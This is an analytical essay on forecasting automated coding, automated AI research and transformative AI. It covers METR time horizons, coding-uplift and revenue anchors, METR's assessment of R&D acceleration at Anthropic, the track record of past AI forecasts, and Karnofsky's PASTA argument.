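The threshold for AC is the hardest input to set. The original model based it only on time horizons, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added two other "anchors", coding uplift and revenue.

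### The time-horizon anchor

METR measures an AI's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and giving the AI the same tasks. The horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time or, for a stricter figure, 80 percent of the time. The 80 percent horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks and estimates in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

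To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose which horizon corresponds to AC, and nobody knows which one does. If the horizon starts at four hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month (about 170 hours) in about 19 months and ten working years (about 20,000 hours) in about 44 months. If it doubles every seven months, those waits are about three years and seven years. The modellers doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to AC.

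They also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. If each one takes 10 percent less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, AI reaches the ten-year horizon in 26 months, instead of the 44 it would take if the doubling time stayed constant, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) will by then use a sizeable part of companies' compute, so companies will no longer be able to scale it up much faster than their total compute. Even so, the post gives a median of three years to AGI.

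### The coding-uplift anchor

The modellers prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extrapolate is uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. They assume it grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at AC and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

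*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so with these inputs AC arrives in May 2028. The table below shows the results of changing one input at a time to other figures that the modellers discuss.

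| Inputs | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32 | September 2028 |

The threshold for AC matters much less here than it does for time horizons, since raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by only four months. Today's uplift matters more. The figure of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, while 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR study of developers. METR thinks its own figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The staff figure is probably too high. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR judged the staff survey in that report to be very weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small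 sample and its framing. METR also noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Kokotajlo defends using staff surveys by arguing that a steady bias doesn't affect the doubling time. If staff always overstate the added part of the uplift (the amount above 1) by the same factor, their estimates of it still double at the true rate. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the added part doubled about every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview being unusually far above Anthropic's trend lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The defence fails if the bias is growing, as it might be if enthusiasm for the tools is spreading through the company.

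### The revenue anchor and the August forecasts

The third anchor is AI companies' revenue, on the assumption that customers pay more for AI that does more valuable work. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, collected the figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026.

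Much of the apparent acceleration in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If those rates are 3.5 and 10, the total grows 4.2-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of it and 6.8-fold when Anthropic has half, although neither company's growth rate has risen. A forecaster who extrapolates the total must therefore decide whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it is the larger of the two.

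All three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging. The agreement supports their estimate of the threshold but not their forecast of how fast effective compute will approach it, because every version of the model takes that forecast from the same simulation. Each author then weighted the anchors and adjusted the result by judgement.

| August 2026 forecast for AC | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
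|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who built the same model and read the same evidence gave dates that differed by two years at the median and by 40 years at the 90th percentile. All the dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

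### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Uplift measures how much faster engineers work, but AI progress may speed up by much less. METR tried to measure the change in progress directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, describes work done from 12 August to 29 October by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and saw internal data that outsiders almost never see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, and estimates of how fast algorithms were improving. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

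METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

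The confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty over how to analyse the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also says that an unusually slow start at Anthropic could have made its estimate too high. A company catching up with its competitors can double its own pace while the whole field speeds up much less, so the 1.4 estimate deserves more attention than it has received for forecasting AI in general.

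The estimate also depends on a few models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training finished between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend, and it raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

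### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Companies can also speed up by hiring, buying chips or having a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Part of the reasoning, as Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours summarises it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

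Staff using the most capable internal model said, in informal polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considers these answers hard to interpret. They are compatible with progress only doubling if staff exaggerate, or if faster staff spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

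The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

How AI helps with research also matters for SAR. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

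### Whether the acceleration will continue

If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the pace could keep rising. Suppose the pace doubles after each batch of progress that would historically have taken two years. At today's doubled pace, the first batch takes 12 months, the second six and the third three, so five batches, or ten historical years of progress, take just under two years. If each batch raises the pace by only 20 percent, because good ideas get harder to find, the five batches take 3.6 years.

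METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further, concluding that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She now works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

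Cotra also thinks that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, defined as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR also said that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

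### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. It also discloses that Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined, and dropped a planned check on how Anthropic divides compute between safety and capabilities.

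ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and of where it stands under its safety policy.

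The redactions weaken some of METR's conclusions more than others. Outsiders can examine at least part of the benchmark trend and argue about which models belong in it. They can't examine the basis for the 80 percent attributed to AI, which is a guess by people who saw the evidence, and the claim that there are no bottlenecks rests on much the same kind of judgment. Forecasts of SAR depend heavily on these last two conclusions.

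### From METR's estimate to SAR in 2027

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. An acceleration of 1.9 times adds 0.9 to the historical rate of 1, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, for a total of 1.72.

The same arithmetic gives 2.6 if the total acceleration is 3, but only 1.3 if it is 1.4, METR's figure for all developers. The lower result would not have been much of a surprise, since Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

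Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Epoch's growth rates from the previous section, 3.6-fold a year for physical compute and threefold for algorithms, give a rough idea of the difference. If compute grows no faster than usual, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast as usual for the combined pace, measured in doublings per year, to rise 1.7-fold. Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more, because algorithmic progress also depends on experiments that need chips.

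Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Kokotajlo's model-based forecast from August, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. By contrast, in spring 2026 the median LEAP expert had given a conditional median of 2050 for a roughly comparable kind of AGI.

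A change this large deserves some suspicion. To raise a 4 percent probability to 50 percent, evidence must be 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An estimate that METR says could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 is hardly that strong, at least for someone who trusted the August model. The change makes more sense if the authors have lost confidence in that model. They looked for what had gone wrong with it, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions.

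They also cited several separate extrapolations for SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion in capabilities | During 2027 |
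| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The date based on research taste is earlier or later depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The date based on uplift per ECI point is December if the staff's own reports of uplift are accurate, or July if AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since.

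Most of the dates are within a year of each other, but the methods are far from independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and these would all be wrong if Anthropic's recent progress were unusual or if its staff overestimated their AI. The extrapolation of automation levels could also give too early a date, because the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest and the trend could flatten well short of full automation. But the extrapolations of research taste, uplift and automation levels don't allow for automation speeding up later progress, which would make their dates too late.

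The February 2027 median is the least convincing figure in the table. To get it, Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulated future that didn't match an acceleration of 1.7 in November, in effect treating an uncertain estimate as an observation. The remaining runs were extreme cases in the original forecast, in which AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

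All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. That is a substantial assumption in late 2026, when Amodei has called for a slower pace, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported him, and Lifland and colleagues themselves want an industry-wide pause. For example, if the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50 percent without a slowdown, and there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that rules it out, the overall chance is 35 percent.

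Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly after METR's report. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for months, and that anyone who needed METR's report to be convinced had been making a mistake. But the companies' statements and METR's estimate rely on overlapping evidence from inside the companies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Real research tasks

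The most direct challenge to these dates comes from data on AI at work. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own staff gave to AI. At Google, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam raised the published number to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long.

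Some of that gap may come from Naam's method. He converted ECI scores into time horizons using a rule of thumb, based on models METR had tested, that every five ECI points double the 80 percent horizon. That rule may not hold for newer models. But METR itself measured four hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

A second reason for the gap is that METR bases its task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster, the remaining gaps would be three- to fourfold, or about two doublings.

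If both horizons grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would put real work only about 18 months behind the benchmarks (five doublings at 3.6 months each). Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Four months is a short period, and staff may give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hold the success rate down. Still, the tasks people delegate are closer to an automated researcher's work than fixed benchmark problems with clear answers are.

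Naam used little data from Anthropic because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he called Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence irresponsible. Without that data, his comparison doesn't directly test METR's estimate, and both could be right. METR measured the speed of improvement on well-specified tasks and was told that most of the benefit came from assisting people. A researcher who divides a project into short pieces, delegates them and checks the results could work much faster with AI that is reliable for only 15 minutes at a time.

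Such a researcher would still be indispensable, though, and SAR requires AI that can replace the whole team. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against SAR in 2027 than against a 1.7-fold acceleration today. Suppose SAR requires an 80 percent success rate on real research tasks that take a working week. The length of task AI can complete at that success rate would have to grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working week 14 months later. That takes just over seven doublings, or one about every two months, which is much faster than METR's recent trend on benchmarks. The requirement could be looser if AI researchers can make many attempts in parallel and reliably recognise the good ones, and it could be easier to meet if the doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

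## How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of SAR in 2027, or of TAI by any date, before the date arrives. But many of the same people have made shorter-term forecasts, and enough of those had resolved by late 2026 to show a pattern. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities and sales would grow. Forecasters who expected little visible effect on economic output or employment have so far been right.

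### Forecasts from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the oldest sizeable source. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of the 38 concerned AI test results. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

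| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more so. The size of the experts' advantage depends on how closely the four results are linked. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, a ratio of 65 to one. But all four depend on the same improvement in language models. If a gold medal at the Olympiad nearly guaranteed the other three results, only that question would count, and the ratio would be less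 than four to one.

The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology. On climate questions, they again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

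Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

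### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later group of forecasters predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, making the group far more bullish than the researchers AI Impacts surveys.

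| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
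| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI was most struck by how much respondents underestimated revenue. This was partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, however, so they did not consistently underestimate its effects on society.

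### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he can include his own forecasts.

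He also chose the questions and graded himself, so outside checks are useful. The checks in the last column of the table come from Epoch AI's survey results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's post on its spring 2026 survey, and Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

| Question | Forecast by others | Todd's own forecast | Outcome according to Todd | Outside check |
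|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% by end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | 40.7% at end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% by end of 2026 (experts) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | at least 33% |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes, published 8 May |
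| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July | $105 billion by August |
| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 | – |

The checks support Todd's general conclusion but not every detail. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the Forecasting Research Institute reports 33 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, not 53. That is still more than twice the experts' forecast for the end of 2026, and it equals their forecast for 2030. But a commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

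The time-horizon forecasts were less clearly wrong than Todd implies. The figure of 3 hours 6 minutes exceeded the public's median forecast but fell slightly short of the other two medians. The four-hour estimate for the same model, quoted in the previous section, would exceed all three. Still, the panel was forecasting the time horizon at the end of the year from a baseline of 1.5 hours, and almost all the growth it expected occurred before the survey closed. Superforecasters also expected slightly longer time horizons than experts did, which doesn't fit Todd's ranking.

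The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate, a question that is still open. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in under ten months, so the experts' date would be right only if progress slowed sharply.

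The superforecasters' revenue forecast was clearly too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic passed it months before the forecast period ended. If the two companies kept growing at the rate Epoch AI found for the year to August, they would finish 2026 with more than $200 billion in revenue, close to Todd's forecast.

The forecast that AI would assist with 4 percent of American work hours by the end of 2025 was slightly below the actual 5.7 percent. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected the share to reach 18 percent by 2030, about four times the level at the time. That level must have been around 4.5 percent, so the forecast for 2025 implied no growth. Reaching 18 percent from 5.7 percent would take growth of about 26 percent a year, so the experts could still be right about 2030.

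Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new rates. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Low scores tend to grow by multiples, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. If a forecaster keeps adding two points instead, the forecasts will soon be far too low.

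But his "almost everyone" is an overstatement. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest's respondents predicted the FrontierMath score a year ahead almost exactly. Todd made his forecast months later, yet predicted a lower score for a date one year after theirs.

### Solving a major mathematics problem

The AI Impacts respondents made a much larger error if a solution OpenAI announced in September 2026 is correct. According to Todd, their median date in December 2024 for AI solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's solution is to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians have yet to validate it.

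The respondents didn't rule this out, since they gave it an even chance of happening by 2054. If the chance were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4 percent chance by September 2026. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts were more optimistic, giving a 60 percent chance by 2040, but their question also counted AI that substantially helped people solve such a problem.

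The AI Impacts date for the mathematics problem was already odd when respondents gave it. HLMI covers *every* task, including this one, yet the same survey put HLMI at 2042, 12 years earlier. For the 2023 survey, VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives 27 years for the mathematics problem, or about 2050, and 2047 for HLMI. Different respondents answered different questions, and a machine might be better than any mathematician for years before it solved a famous problem. But a gap of 12 years suggests that respondents were reacting to how hard each question sounded, as they may have done with full automation of labour.

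### Forecasts that were too fast

Progress has so far been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's numbers with what happened and gives each a pace, where 1 means the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June in the scenario. The actual rise lasted until October, three times as long, so its pace was about a third.

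Their overall figure in February 2026 was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75 percent. The results varied a lot between measures:

- SWE-bench Verified was meant to reach 85 percent by mid-2025 from a starting point of 72, but the best score was 74.5.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
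- METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had first published, which contained an error.
- The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the total depends on how they combined the results. Averaging within categories first gives 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, which they consider a worse indicator.

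In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75 percent, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. When they adjusted for this with the AI Futures Model, they got a transition from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

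Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* is roughly what its authors should have expected, since their median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. It is also compatible with Todd's finding that other predictions were too slow. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

Prominent individuals have a worse record, at least by some counts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known public predictions settled by September 2026. Four predicted faster progress than occurred, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code that year. The fifth, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, was correct. The site is anonymous, and because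 it deliberately picks the loudest predictions, its 20 percent success rate doesn't measure how accurate such people usually are.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. If the same ratio applies to longer forecasts, AGI might take three to nine years when a leader predicts it in three.

### Growth and employment

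Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that none have appeared. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Danish labour market that also found minimal effects through early 2024.

AI companies' sales can double repeatedly without much effect on world economic growth, so a forecaster could badly underestimate AI revenue and still be right about growth. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, and the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by August 2026 is about a thousandth of that.

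It was also an easy forecast to get right. The no-change rule would have predicted "no visible effect yet", and people who expect TAI in 2030 could agree on that with people who expect it in 2100. Economists have found that companies may spend years reorganising before a new technology makes them more productive, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. We would therefore expect a flat period early in a transformation as well as in a world where none is coming.

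A forecaster in 2025 might have expected near-perfect FrontierMath scores in 2030 and visible economic effects soon afterwards. The scores arrived more than three years early, but the effects haven't followed. That forecaster should now expect capability milestones sooner, but should also conclude that high benchmark scores are further from economic transformation than they seemed.

The capability results are a reason to expect AGI sooner, at least for people who based their dates on how quickly they expected benchmarks to improve. The same goes for TAI defined as a system that *could* transform the world. The results are much weaker evidence about TAI defined by economic growth, because that date also depends on the deployment lag, which recent forecasts have hardly tested.

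LEAP's experts gave their median of 2050 in spring 2026, after the previous year's surprises in mathematics and programming scores, so the date already takes some of that news into account. Readers who adjust it for those surprises risk correcting the same error twice. On a ten-point scale of technological impact, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes may still have been too small.

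### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

One could also rescale a long forecast by the size of the short-range error, though this may not be justified. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent in 2030, more than five years away. They reached 94 percent in 13 months, about five times as fast. Dividing LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI by five would move the date from 2050 to about 2031.

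This calculation assumes that everything between today's systems and AGI will arrive as early as the benchmark scores did. If only half of the expected 24 years depends on that kind of progress, and the rest depends on things like reliability in long projects, the date moves only to about 2040. No resolved forecast shows the right fraction.

Sarma and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the calibration problem. Nobody has a scored record of predicting AGI, and older predictions were mostly informal and vague. When researchers analysed 95 of them, they couldn't tell the experts' dates apart from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. A forecaster who is well calibrated about next year's test scores may not be well calibrated about general intelligence. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know forecasting, but neither group knows both,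 and there is no evidence on how to weight their estimates.

The resolved questions offer some discouraging evidence about whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. In the Persuasion Tournament, participants' short-range accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests one explanation. Ege Erdil expects AGI decades later than Lifland does, largely because he trusts benchmarks less as a measure of how far away it is. Two people can therefore forecast the same benchmark scores for next year and disagree by decades about AGI, so checking the scores won't show which of them is right.

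Most evidence of superforecasters' skill also comes from much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as good at telling which events would happen as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The time until 2050 is nearly 30 times as long as 300 days.

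Most of the resolved AI questions also concern benchmarks, which differ from real work in ways that matter for AGI. The tasks in RE-Bench are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many parallel tasks. Companies also have an interest in high scores. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking. This doesn't prove that the later FrontierMath scores were inflated, but a forecast can underestimate how fast scores will rise without underestimating progress in the ability itself by as much.

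Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Yet they rate the general move towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it. That rating seems too high, because the three draw on much of the same evidence. They give specific dates a low rating, which seems more reasonable.

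The next large set of Persuasion Tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. A yes would favour the experts strongly, since they gave it nine times the probability, while a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly, since they gave it 99 percent and the experts 91 percent.

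## Whether automated science could be transformative without general intelligence

Bostrom's conclusion about AGI would be a poor guide to transformative AI (TAI) if AI can transform the world without being general. Karnofsky argued in his 2021 post on PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) that AI might do this by automating research. If he is right, TAI could arrive well before AGI, unless automating research requires something close to AGI, in which case the two should arrive at about the same time.

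### The PASTA argument

Karnofsky's argument depends on four premises:

1. Much faster innovation would transform the world, as it did in the Industrial Revolution.
2. The number of human minds working on new ideas limits the pace of innovation.
3. AI could do everything that people now do to advance science and technology.
4. A collection of systems could do this together, so no single system has to be general.

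The first premise is fairly easy to accept, because Karnofsky names specific inventions that could transform the world instead of relying on history to repeat itself. They include digital people (computer simulations of human minds), engineered bioweapons and robot armies. Some of these would change history even if economic growth stayed ordinary.

Human minds limit innovation because their number grows slowly. In the data Davidson used, American research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, a rate at which it takes about 61 years to grow 13-fold. The compute in the largest AI training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year, or 13-fold in two years. If the compute for running AI researchers grew as fast, their number could too. They might also make better or cheaper AI researchers, which would speed up the growth further. Karnofsky thinks computers haven't started this loop because they can do only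 part of the work of developing new ideas and copying themselves more efficiently, so people still limit how fast the rest gets done.

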